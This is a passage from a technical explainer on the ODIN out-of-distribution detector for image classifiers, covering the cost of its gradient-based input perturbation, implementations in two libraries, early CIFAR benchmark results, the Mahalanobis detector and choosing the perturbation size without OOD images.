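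Even at T = 1, the perturbation may help with the ID images that a detector is most likely to reject, because their scores are middling and their gradients have not vanished.

But the lack of room near 1 can't explain poor results for ODIN at T = 1000, where the ranking depends on the average gap, which has no upper limit. If the perturbation fails on near-OOD images at that temperature, a likelier reason is that their gradients are about as large as those of ID images. The very small ε that worked best for the 20 held-out classes also suggests this, though the best temperature in that test was 1.

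## Why does the perturbation need backpropagation, and how much slower does it make detection?

The direction that raises the score differs between images, so ODIN has to compute a new gradient for every image, ID or OOD. This takes a backward pass through the whole network, followed by another forward pass to score the altered image.

### Why a stored direction won't do

If each logit were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the perturbation could use a stored direction for each class. At a high temperature, the perturbation widens the average gap between the top logit and the others. For an image classified as "cat", the gradient of that gap would be the cat weights minus the average weights of the other classes, whatever the image looked like. A developer could store the signs of this gradient for each class, ten sets in all for CIFAR-10, and never run a backward pass.

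ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero, rule this out. In a toy network that sees only two pixel values, a and b, suppose one unit applies ReLU to a − b, another applies it to b − a, and the average gap is the sum of their outputs. The gap is then large whenever either pixel is much brighter than the other.

| Image | a | b | Gap | Step that widens the gap | Gap after its own step of 0.01 | Gap after the other image's step |
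|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.50 | a up, b down | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.50 | a down, b up | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Both images have the same predicted class and the same gap, but they need opposite steps. Applying one image's step to the other would lower the second image's score.

A full-sized ReLU network is piecewise linear, a fact Hein and colleagues use in their proof. *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions* (Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues, 2022) describes each linear region as one combination of active and inactive units. Within a region, the high-temperature direction for a given predicted class is constant, so in principle a developer could store one direction per class and region. But 100 units already allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and image classifiers have far more units.

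### Why one backward pass is enough

Finding the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time would take 3,073 forward passes for a CIFAR-10 image, one for the original and one for each of its 3,072 values. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, would need 150,529 passes.

A backward pass goes through the layers only once, from the score back to the pixels, and each step reuses the gradients from the previous one. Each layer takes about as much work as it did in the forward pass, regardless of how many pixels the image has.

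To see why, take a layer with *a* inputs and *b* outputs, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The layer has *a* × *b* weights, and there are three things to compute:

- **Outputs (forward pass).** Each of the *b* outputs is a sum of *a* products, which makes *a* × *b* multiplications.
- **Gradients for the inputs.** Each input affects all *b* outputs, so its gradient is a sum of *b* products. For *a* inputs, that again makes *a* × *b* multiplications.
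- **Gradients for the weights.** Each weight's gradient is one input times the gradient of one output, so the *a* × *b* weights need *a* × *b* multiplications.

Convolutional layers, which apply a small set of weights at many positions in the image, follow the same rule at every position. Other operations, such as setting negative numbers to zero, add comparatively little computation.

Training needs gradients for both the weights and each layer's inputs, so a full backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. ODIN never changes the weights, so it can skip their gradients and compute only those for the inputs, which takes about as much compute as one forward pass.

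### Three or four forward passes in total

The cost of ODIN, in units of one forward pass, therefore depends on whether the code skips the weight gradients:

| Step | Weight gradients skipped | Weight gradients computed |
|---|---|---|
| First forward pass, which also gives the label | 1 | 1 |
| Backward pass to the image | 1 | 1 |
| Weight gradients | 0 | 1 |
| Second forward pass, on the altered image | 1 | 1 |
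| Total | 3 | 4 |
| Extra cost over classification alone | 200% | 300% |

A detector that takes several gradient steps instead of one needs another forward and backward pass for each additional step.

The softmax baseline needs only the first forward pass. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports running times for four networks, and computing the softmax score added at most 1% to the time of a forward pass.

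The higher total agrees with figures in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which lists the extra computation that nine detectors need on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet. ODIN needs the most, adding 4,907 billion arithmetic operations per batch, which the paper gives as 300% of a forward pass. The next largest figure is 113%, for a detector that measures an image's distance from each of the 1,000 classes.

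If the 4,907 billion operations ODIN adds are 300% of a forward pass, one forward pass takes about 1,636 billion. Lee and colleagues use batches of 200 images, so that is about 8.2 billion operations per image. This fits the usual estimate for a ResNet-50 of about 4.1 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition. They attribute ODIN's extra cost to one more forward pass and a full backward pass. The extra forward pass accounts for 100%, so the backward pass accounts for the other 200%, as much as two forward passes.

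A figure of exactly 300.00%, though, suggests that Lee and colleagues applied the same two-to-one rule instead of counting the operations as the code ran, so the match isn't independent evidence for that ratio. The figure also includes the unnecessary weight gradients. Skipping them would reduce ODIN's extra computation to about 3,271 billion operations per batch.

These ratios hardly depend on the size of the network. The perturbation takes longer on a larger network, but so does classification, by about the same factor. Temperature scaling takes too little time to matter at any size. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (2026) nevertheless states that ODIN can scale less well to larger networks because of the overhead of both steps.

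### Measured running times

Hardware performs some operations much more efficiently than others, so operation counts don't determine running times. In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), Macêdo, Ren and colleagues timed classifiers with and without the perturbation, one image at a time, on a graphics processor (GPU) and on an ordinary processor (CPU). Hebbalaguppe and colleagues timed ODIN on a GPU, averaging over 10,000 images.

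| Source | Network (trained on CIFAR-10) | Hardware | Softmax baseline | With perturbation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macêdo and colleagues | DenseNet | GTX 1080 Ti GPU | 11.6 ms | 39.2 ms | 3.4 |
| Macêdo and colleagues | ResNet | GTX 1080 Ti GPU | 4.5 ms | 15.4 ms | 3.4 |
| Macêdo and colleagues | DenseNet | Core i7-4790K CPU | 18.1 ms | 242.4 ms | 13.4 |
| Macêdo and colleagues | ResNet | Core i7-4790K CPU | 22.3 ms | 250.4 ms | 11.2 |
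| Hebbalaguppe and colleagues | DenseNet | RTX 2060 GPU | 0.7 ms | 3.1 ms | 4.4 |

The GPU ratios are close to the expected three or four. Macêdo and colleagues' times for the perturbation cover only what they call the preprocessing phase, whereas their baseline times cover classification and detection. If preprocessing ends before the second forward pass, the full GPU ratio would be about 4.4, the same as in Hebbalaguppe and colleagues' test.

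Two other comparisons on GPUs gave similar results. In *FOOD*, Amit, Levy and colleagues (2020) propose a detector that needs no backward pass and takes about as long as the softmax baseline. They timed it against Generalized ODIN, a later version of ODIN that uses the same kind of perturbation but requires a modified network. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 and run on an RTX 2080 Ti, Generalized ODIN took more than four times as long as their detector. The times include classification and are averages over five networks.

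The other comparison, in *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025), used an RTX 3090 and batches of 1, 4 and 16 images. It found that ODIN could be more than three times slower than the softmax baseline at small batch sizes. The paper attributes the slowdown to the second forward pass, but that pass only about doubles the baseline's work, so the rest must come mainly from the backward pass.

The CPU ratios of 11 to 13 are much higher than the operation count predicts, and Macêdo and colleagues don't explain why. Their software may have had a highly optimised forward pass for CPUs but a slower backward pass. The results come from a single CPU model and date from 2020, so current software may well do better.

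Macêdo and colleagues also presume that energy use and the amount of computation rise by the same factors as running time. This can't be right for computation, because running time rises about 3.4-fold on the GPU and more than 11-fold on the CPU, even though the network performs essentially the same arithmetic on both. Energy use would have to be measured separately.

Their stronger point is that retraining a network to detect OOD inputs better happens only once, while a perturbation slows the processing of every image for as long as the system is in use. At their GPU speeds, classifying a million images one at a time with the DenseNet would take 3.2 hours without the perturbation and at least 10.9 hours with it.

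### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time between an image's arrival and the system's answer, and throughput is how many images the system handles per second. A slower detector worsens both, but extra hardware can fix only throughput.

Suppose a camera produces 30 images a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each. On Macêdo and colleagues' GPU, the DenseNet classifies an image in 11.6 milliseconds and keeps up. With the perturbation it needs at least 39.2 milliseconds, so it can handle at most 25 images a second and falls behind. Adding a second GPU and alternating images between them would let the system keep up, but each answer would still arrive at least 39 milliseconds after its image.

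ODIN's three passes must run one after another for a single image. The backward pass needs the predicted class and intermediate results from the first forward pass, and the second forward pass needs the altered image. The label is ready after the first pass, so a system could report it immediately and add any OOD warning later. This helps only if nothing acts on the label before the warning arrives, which would be hard to guarantee in a self-driving car, for example.

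Throughput is easier to improve, because a GPU can process many images in parallel. A single small image leaves most of a GPU idle, and starting each layer's computation can take much of the time. Macêdo and colleagues' baseline times fit this explanation. The DenseNet was faster than the ResNet on the CPU but took more than twice as long on the GPU, so the amount of arithmetic can't have determined the GPU times.

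Hebbalaguppe and colleagues don't give a batch size, but their baseline time of 0.7 milliseconds for a DenseNet, compared with Macêdo and colleagues' 11.6, suggests that they processed many images at once. If so, their figures describe throughput, which was about 1,430 images a second for the baseline and 320 for ODIN.

ODIN works in batches. The code averages the losses of all the images and runs one backward pass. Each image still gets its own gradient, since its pixels affect only its own loss. Averaging makes the gradients smaller, but ODIN uses only their signs. The network has to be in evaluation mode if it uses batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales its inputs. In training mode, this layer uses averages over the current batch, which would let the images affect each other's gradients. In evaluation mode, it uses stored averages instead.

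### Memory for the backward pass

In ordinary classification, the software can discard a layer's output as soon as no later layer needs it. A backward pass needs some of these outputs again, so the software has to keep them until the pass has used them.

The layer outputs stored for backpropagation take up a lot of memory. The first layer of a ResNet-50 turns a photograph into 64 grids of 112 by 112 numbers, or about 800,000 numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 3.2 megabytes. A batch of 200 photographs needs 640 megabytes for this layer alone, and the network has about 50 layers. A GPU may therefore have to use smaller batches for ODIN than for plain classification, which lowers throughput further.

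Lee and colleagues' comparison also has a column for memory, which covers only what a detector stores between batches. By that measure, ODIN needs eight bytes for two numbers, while a detector that compares each image with the ImageNet training images needs more than 10 gigabytes. The column leaves out intermediate results, which are ODIN's main use of memory.

Skipping the weight gradients saves memory as well as time. A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so their gradients would take up about 100 megabytes. In principle, the stored intermediate results can shrink too. The software needs a layer's original inputs to compute its weight gradients, but it only needs to know whether a ReLU unit was active to carry gradients back through it.

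Another option is to keep only some of the intermediate results and recompute the others during the backward pass. This can save a lot of memory, but it requires as much as one extra forward pass of computation.

### How two libraries implement it

Software for running trained networks normally turns gradients off. PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework, has an "inference mode" that saves time and memory by not recording what a backward pass would need. The ODIN code in pytorch-ood prints a warning if this mode is on, because the perturbation can't work with it. The code then turns the mode off, turns gradients on, and copies the image if it was created in inference mode.

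According to the library's documentation, detection takes two forward passes and one backward pass. However, the code doesn't turn off gradients for the weights, so unless the user has already frozen them, PyTorch computes and stores a gradient for every weight. This raises the total work from the equivalent of three forward passes to four.

The function returns only the detection score and discards the logits from the first forward pass. If a system runs the classifier separately to get its label, it repeats that pass, and the total rises to the equivalent of five forward passes. A developer can avoid the repeated pass by taking the label from ODIN's first pass, and can avoid computing unneeded weight gradients by freezing the weights.

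Another library, called detectors, sets ε to 0 unless the user chooses a value. With that default, the code skips the backward pass and runs the network once, with gradients off. Begon and Geurts, in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, point out that ODIN with ε at 0 is just temperature scaling and avoids the slow part. Anyone who tests ODIN with these defaults will therefore find it about as fast as the softmax baseline, but won't have tested the perturbation.

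When ε is above 0, the detectors code runs the same three passes and also leaves the weights unfrozen. It first puts the network in evaluation mode, and it switches gradients off for the second forward pass to avoid storing unneeded intermediate results. It doesn't switch gradients on for the backward pass, so if the user has them off, as is normal when running a trained network, the code stops with an error.

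The detectors library has the same loss-function error as pytorch-ood, but it does apply the temperature to the final score. Its suggested tuning range for perturbation size ends at 0.005, a tenth of pytorch-ood's default.

### Systems that provide no gradients

ODIN requires full access to the network's structure and weights, which Begon and Geurts call white-box access. Many deployed systems don't provide this, or provide it in a form that can't run a backward pass.

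*Secure On-Device Video OOD Detection Without Backpropagation* (2025) states that computing gradients exceeds the capacity of many edge devices, such as cameras and phones that process data locally. This refers to training on the device, which demands more than ODIN because it also computes weight gradients and updates the weights. A device that can't train a network might still be able to run ODIN's backward pass, but it would need enough memory for the intermediate results.

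Developers also often convert a trained network to run in an inference engine, a program designed to run forward passes quickly. The engine may merge layers and usually has no backward pass. A developer can sometimes add the gradient computation to the converted network as extra layers, or keep the original network alongside it. Both options take extra work and memory, and the second runs part of the computation outside the faster engine.

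Quantised networks store numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. This rounding turns a smooth function into a step function, so a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output unchanged, and the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. A developer can get around this by taking the gradient from the original, unrounded network.

Rounding may also remove the perturbation. If a quantised network accepts only the 256 pixel values of an ordinary image file, an input perturbed with an ε as small as 0.0014 rounds back to the original image, and the second forward pass gives the same score as the first.

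A classifier behind a remote interface usually returns labels or probabilities but no gradients. A user could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, but this would take 3,073 requests for a single CIFAR-10 image, and rounding might hide the changes. In the earlier example with a score of 0.6, changing one typical pixel value by 0.001 raised the score to only 0.60006, so an interface that rounds probabilities to three decimal places would show no change.

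Temperature scaling avoids this problem because it needs only one request per image, provided the interface returns the probabilities of all the classes with enough decimal places. The logarithms of these probabilities equal the logits minus a constant, so dividing them by T and applying the softmax again gives the same score as dividing the original logits.

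## How much did the perturbation improve detection in the early tests?

In the first tests of ODIN, FPR95 fell by between zero and 88 percentage points, depending on the network and the OOD images. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling produced most of the improvement and the perturbation usually added a few points. A detector from 2018 applied the same kind of perturbation to a different score and gained far more from it, but most of that gain disappeared when the detector also used the network's earlier layers.

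### The 2017 tests

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested a 100-layer DenseNet and a 28-layer Wide ResNet in *Principled Detection of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the first version of the ODIN paper. They trained each network separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The Wide ResNet classified more accurately, with error rates of 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 19.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.8% and 22.4% for the DenseNet. The final version of the paper added a narrower Wide ResNet and a small classifier of handwritten digits.

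The tests of the CIFAR networks used seven OOD datasets. Two came from Tiny ImageNet, one of small patches cropped from its photographs and one of whole photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Two more were made the same way from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. The others were iSUN, which also shows scenes, and two kinds of random noise.

For each network and OOD collection, the researchers held out 1,000 OOD images for tuning. They tried 210 settings, combining ten temperatures with 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004, and kept the one with the lowest FPR95. They then tested ODIN on the remaining images. ODIN therefore had the advantage of being tuned on the same kind of OOD images it was tested on, whereas the softmax baseline has no settings to tune. Hsu and colleagues object to this tuning because a deployed system wouldn't have a sample of the OOD images it will face.

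| Network and training data | OOD images | FPR95, softmax baseline | FPR95, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet, 80 CIFAR-100 classes | The other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |
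| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |

The first row of the table is the paper's headline result. On the same images, the share of OOD images accepted fell only half as much for the Wide ResNet, so a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily benefit more. Its AUROC rose from 92.9% to 94.2%, while the DenseNet's rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. The DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 had the largest drop in OOD images accepted, 38 points, but it still accepted 44% of them.

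ODIN helped much less in the last three rows, which are near-OOD tests. Liang and colleagues measured how far each OOD collection lay from the 80 training classes using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. The 20 held-out classes, which were the hardest to detect, were also the closest, at 0.057. The distance was about 0.10 to 0.12 for the shrunken photographs and at least 0.40 for the cropped ones.

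Some of the easier collections may have been easy partly because detectors were reacting to image damage instead of unfamiliar content. *CSI* (2020) found that a faulty resizing operation had left artificial noise in the shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images. A simple measure of image smoothness, with no classifier involved, detected them surprisingly well. The 80/20 split doesn't have this problem because all its images come from CIFAR-100.

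The results also changed between versions of the paper. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on shrunken Tiny ImageNet, ODIN's FPR95 was 58.2% in the first version and 44.3% in the later one, although the baseline was almost the same (82.5% in the first version). The temperature was 1000 both times, but the chosen ε fell from 0.0028 to 0.0022, and the researchers may also have retrained the network. The 14-point difference is larger than any improvement from the perturbation in the comparison below.

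### Separating the two steps

The ODIN paper has no table of results for each step, but one of its experiments makes it possible to work them out for the CIFAR-10 networks. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on one OOD collection and then tested it on the others. The settings tuned on cropped LSUN (T = 1000, ε = 0) show temperature scaling alone. Tuning on shrunken Tiny ImageNet gave the same temperature with an ε of 0.0014 for the DenseNet and 0.0011 for the Wide ResNet. The difference between the two sets of results is the effect of the perturbation:

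| OOD images | DenseNet: baseline | Temperature only | Both steps | Wide ResNet: baseline | Temperature only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 38.9% | 27.1% | 24.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% | 45.6% | 32.9% | 25.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% | 35.0% | 21.8% | 31.3% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% | 35.0% | 25.6% | 18.0% |
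| iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% | 40.6% | 28.9% | 21.7% |
| Average | 37.1% | 10.5% | 7.3% | 39.0% | 27.3% | 24.2% |

On average, temperature scaling alone lowered FPR95 by 27 points on the DenseNet and 12 on the Wide ResNet. Adding the perturbation lowered it by about three more points on each. Temperature scaling accounts for roughly 90% of the DenseNet's total improvement and 80% of the Wide ResNet's, and it adds almost no computation.

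A three-point gain understates the perturbation's effect on most collections. On four of the five, it removed 35% to 54% of the errors that the DenseNet still made after temperature scaling, and 10% to 30% of the Wide ResNet's. In applications where accepting any OOD image has serious consequences, halving the remaining errors could justify several times the computation.

The average is low because the perturbation made detection worse on cropped LSUN, by about 6 points on the DenseNet and 9 on the Wide ResNet. This fits the explanation that the perturbation works only if ID images have larger gradients than OOD images. In Liang and colleagues' plot of gradient sizes for a DenseNet, cropped LSUN was the only collection whose gradients were not generally smaller than those of the ID images. In the main tests, tuning prevented this loss by setting ε to zero for that collection. A deployed detector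 needs a single ε for all images, so a nonzero value would improve detection on some and worsen it on others.

The digit classifier didn't need the perturbation. Its chosen ε was zero for all five OOD collections, and the softmax baseline already detected several of them almost perfectly.

### The perturbation without temperature scaling

These figures measure only what the perturbation adds after temperature scaling. Used alone, it might achieve some of the same improvement. For the CIFAR-10 networks, Liang and colleagues show the effect of different values of ε at T = 1 only in graphs. Their ROC curves at T = 1000 show that an ε of 0.008, twice the largest value in their search, made detection worse.

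Exact numbers for the perturbation alone are available only where the tuned temperature was 1. This was true of the DenseNet trained on 80 classes, so the perturbation caused the entire fall from 84.1% to 81.1% on the other 20. It was also true of the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on uniform noise, where FPR95 fell from 88.3% to 0.5%. The perturbation alone can therefore barely improve detection or make it almost perfect, depending on the OOD images.

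The result on noise may also depend on leaving the temperature at 1. In the first version of the paper, which fixed T at 1000, ODIN's FPR95 on uniform noise was 99.8%. But the baseline was also different, at 100%, so the network or the noise images must have changed between versions, and comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

### A proof with a demanding assumption

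In the first version of the paper, Liang and colleagues also prove that the perturbation strictly reduces the detection error when the temperature is large enough and ε is in a suitable range. They describe the required conditions as mild.

One of these conditions is very strong. For each image, take the gaps between the second-largest logit and the logits below it, add them up and divide by N − 1. The theorem assumes that this number is above some value λ₁ for every ID image and below a smaller value λ₂ for every OOD image, with

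λ₁ − λ₂ > 2 · ln(N − 1)

For ten classes, the guarantee requires the two groups to be at least 4.4 apart. If they were, a detector could compute this number for each image from the original logits, put a threshold between λ₂ and λ₁, and make no errors, without temperature scaling or a perturbation. For real images the groups overlap, so the guarantee has little relevance to them, and the case for the perturbation depends on the experiments.

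### The Mahalanobis detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces the softmax score with a distance. Its detector measures how far an image's features (the 512 numbers from which the ResNet computes the logits) are from those of the training images. It can therefore flag an image that is far from every known class even if the softmax gives one of them a high probability.

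Before deployment, a developer runs the training images through the network and computes the average features of each class, μ_c. The developer also computes a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how much the features vary around these averages and how they vary together. For a new image x with features f(x), the score is

M(x) = max over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

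This score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that is 2 away from the class average in only the first feature has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1. An image that is 2 away in only the second has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16, because that feature rarely varies so much.

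The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Lee and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, the class probabilities take the same form as a softmax classifier's. That makes the assumption compatible with the network but doesn't prove it. To check it, they classified images by their nearest class average. On CIFAR-10, this raised their ResNet's accuracy from 93.6% with softmax to 94.1%, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered their DenseNet's from 77.6% to 74.0%. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) later found that the assumption often fits badly on models where the detector does poorly, and improved detection by rescaling all feature vectors to the same length.

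The perturbation has the same form as ODIN's, with the new score in place of the log probability:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

The perturbation moves the image's features towards the nearest class average, and the detector then measures the distance again. If an ID image and an OOD image both start at a distance of 4, each has a score of −16, the negative of the squared distance. If the perturbation brings the ID image to a distance of 3 and the OOD image only to 3.5, their scores become −9 and −12.25, and a threshold can separate them.

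ODIN's explanation for why the perturbation should work doesn't carry over directly to a score based on squared distance. The gradient of a squared distance is twice the distance times the gradient of the distance. Images far from every class, which are more likely to be OOD, therefore tend to have larger gradients. Lee and colleagues justify the perturbation by its experimental results.

### How much the perturbation adds once layers are combined

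Lee and colleagues also computed the distance at several depths in the network and took a weighted sum of the scores. Early layers keep details of the image that later ones discard. For shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, the early layers often detected OOD images better than the last one, though the resizing noise in those collections may be part of the reason. The researchers chose the weights using 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, again from the collection they were testing.

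They measured the effect of each addition on a ResNet with 34 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the house numbers of SVHN:

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 67.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.5% | 93.9% |
| Mahalanobis with perturbation | 7.7% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis with combined layers | 8.6% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% | 99.1% |

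The perturbation lowers FPR95 by 38 points when the detector uses only the last layer, but by only 5 points when it combines layers, where it also raises AUROC by 0.8. The gains from the two additions therefore overlap heavily, and combining layers achieves nearly the same result as the perturbation but needs no backward pass. Adding the perturbation to the combined layers still removes more than half of the remaining errors, as it did for ODIN on some collections.

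Combining layers and using the perturbation takes a lot of computation, because the detector computes a separate perturbation for each layer. If it uses five layers, located after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the network's computation, each needs a backward pass from that layer to the pixels and a second forward pass up to that layer. The five backward passes equal three full ones, and so do the five forward passes. With the original forward pass, the total is seven full passes, compared with three for ODIN if the code skips the weight gradients. Combining layers without the perturbation takes one forward pass and some distance calculations that need little computation.

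The full detector, with both additions, had a higher AUROC than ODIN in all 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD collection that Lee and colleagues tested. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 on shrunken LSUN was 9.1%, compared with 54.4% for ODIN. However, none of the 18 was a near-OOD test such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

In the same comparison, ODIN didn't always beat the softmax baseline on both measures, even when tuned on the right OOD images. Its FPR95 was lower in all 18 cases, but its AUROC was also lower in four of them, all with networks trained on SVHN. In the worst case, AUROC fell from 91.6% to 89.4%. ODIN also uses temperature scaling, so these results don't show whether that or the perturbation lowered the AUROC.

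Lee and colleagues published the breakdown for only one pair of datasets, so the 5 points may not be typical. Better ways of combining layers can make up for leaving out the perturbation. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) converts each layer's distance into a p-value, a measure of how unusual that distance would be for an ID image, and merges the p-values with a standard statistical test. This improved on the original Mahalanobis detector's results by 2.82% without perturbation.

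## Can the perturbation size be chosen without out-of-distribution examples?

A developer can choose ε using only ID images, and Hsu and colleagues proposed a rule for doing so in 2020. But the benefit of the perturbation also depends on how it affects OOD images, which a developer can't measure using only ID images. With ε chosen by this rule, ODIN did much better than the softmax baseline on networks trained on CIFAR-100, but its average AUROC was below the baseline's on networks trained on CIFAR-10.

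The rule addresses the objection that Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on the same kind of OOD images they tested it on. A developer can't do this for a deployed system, because they don't know which unfamiliar images will arrive. If they did, training a second classifier to recognise those images might work better than ODIN.

### Tuning on one collection and testing on another

Liang and colleagues argue that the choice of tuning images appears to be unimportant. Using networks trained on CIFAR-10, they tuned ODIN on each of their seven OOD datasets in turn and tested the resulting settings on all seven. For the DenseNet, six of the tuning datasets gave identical results. Tuning on the seventh, cropped LSUN, selected an ε of zero, meaning no perturbation, and roughly doubled FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet. For the Wide ResNet, FPR95 on resized Tiny ImageNet was between 25.5% and 27.9% with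 six of the tuning datasets and 32.9% with cropped LSUN.

Two of the six datasets were random noise, which anyone can generate. On shrunken Tiny ImageNet, tuning on noise didn't worsen the DenseNet's result, but it made the Wide ResNet's 2.4 points worse. This is the best evidence that ODIN doesn't need real OOD images for tuning.

The evidence covers only CIFAR-10 networks, though. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best ε ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038, and tuning on noise gave a temperature of 1, which would have turned temperature scaling off. None of the seven collections was near-OOD either. For the DenseNet trained on 80 classes, the best ε for the 20 held-out classes was at most a tenth of the best ε for any other collection, so the choice of tuning images would have mattered a great deal.

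Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, also report that the published cropped images each have a black frame two pixels wide, which makes detection easier. Removing the frame lowered ODIN's AUROC on cropped LSUN from 94.7% to 87.9% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. The frame alone can't explain why the best ε for cropped LSUN was zero, because the cropped Tiny ImageNet images have the same frame and their best ε was 0.0014.

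### A test with three datasets

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, built a test around the tuning objection. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Choose the detector's settings and its threshold using ID images and one OOD dataset.
3. Measure how often the detector is right on ID images and a different OOD dataset, giving the two groups equal weight.

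They repeated this for 308 combinations of three datasets and compared 34 variants of about 15 methods. One method was an ordinary image classifier trained to separate the ID images from the first OOD dataset. It was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the OOD images came from the third, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on known OOD images is therefore poor at detecting other kinds.

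ODIN, tuned over the range that Liang and colleagues suggest, did best on the larger and more varied images. But every method's average accuracy was only 60% to 78%, and Shafaei and colleagues conclude that none is ready to use on such images. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images and has an accuracy of 78% would wrongly accept 39% of OOD images.

ODIN kept its lead over other methods when it was tuned on a different OOD dataset from the one it was tested on, but its accuracy was far below what the original tests suggested. The threshold may explain part of the shortfall, because Shafaei and colleagues also chose it using the first OOD dataset, and a badly placed threshold lowers accuracy even when the scores rank images well. They didn't test ODIN without its perturbation, so its lead may come mostly from temperature scaling.

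Techapanurak and colleagues repeated the test with more OOD datasets and measured AUROC, which needs no threshold. The average AUROC of both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector still varied with the tuning dataset. For the Mahalanobis detector, the best tuning dataset depended on which OOD dataset it had to detect. Gaussian noise or photographs of scenes worked best for detecting shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, while images of digits or letters worked best for detecting pictures of clothing.

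### Choosing ε from ID images alone

Hsu and colleagues fix the temperature at 1000 and choose ε by how much it raises the scores of ID images that they kept out of training. In symbols, the chosen value is

ε* = the ε that maximises Σ S(x̃), summed over the ID validation images

where x̃ is the perturbed image and S is the detector's score. They try six values, each double the one before: 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. With such wide spacing the search can overshoot, so they suggest halving the result. If the average score peaks at 0.01, for example, the detector uses 0.005.

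The rule needs neither OOD images nor class labels, and it gives a single ε for every kind of OOD image. The search also takes little compute. The gradient is computed on the original image, so it is the same for all six values, and each validation image needs only one backward pass.

The reasoning relies on ID images having larger gradients than OOD images. At a high temperature, a small perturbation widens the average gap between the top logit and the others by about ε times the sum of that gap's absolute input gradients. If the sum averages G_ID for ID images and G_OOD for OOD images, then

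separation after = separation before + ε · (G_ID − G_OOD)

When G_ID is larger, increasing ε separates the groups further as long as the approximation holds. Once it breaks down, the ID scores stop rising, so the average ID score should peak roughly where increasing ε stops helping.

### Where the inference is weak

The rule measures the effect on ID images only, so it assumes that G_OOD is smaller without checking. Suppose the chosen ε raises the average gap of ID images from 10 to 12, and two OOD collections respond differently:

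| Images | Average gap before | Average gap after | Separation from ID before | Separation from ID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 10 | 12 | | |
| OOD collection A | 6 | 6.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| OOD collection B | 8 | 11 | 2 | 1 |

The perturbation improves detection on collection A and worsens it on collection B, but the rule gives the same ε for both because the in-distribution scores are the same.

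The rule also can't select an ε of zero, which would mean leaving the perturbation out. The six values don't include zero, and the smallest possible result after halving is 0.00125. Even if zero were included, some positive ε would practically always give a higher average, because a small enough step in the direction of the gradient never lowers the score. On Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, zero was best for cropped LSUN, and the two Wide ResNets often did best with values below 0.001. If both papers measure ε on the same pixel scale, the rule can't select those values either.

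A third problem is that a higher average score doesn't guarantee a lower FPR95. FPR95 depends on the ID images with the lowest scores, and the average can rise even if those scores barely change.

### How ODIN performed with this rule

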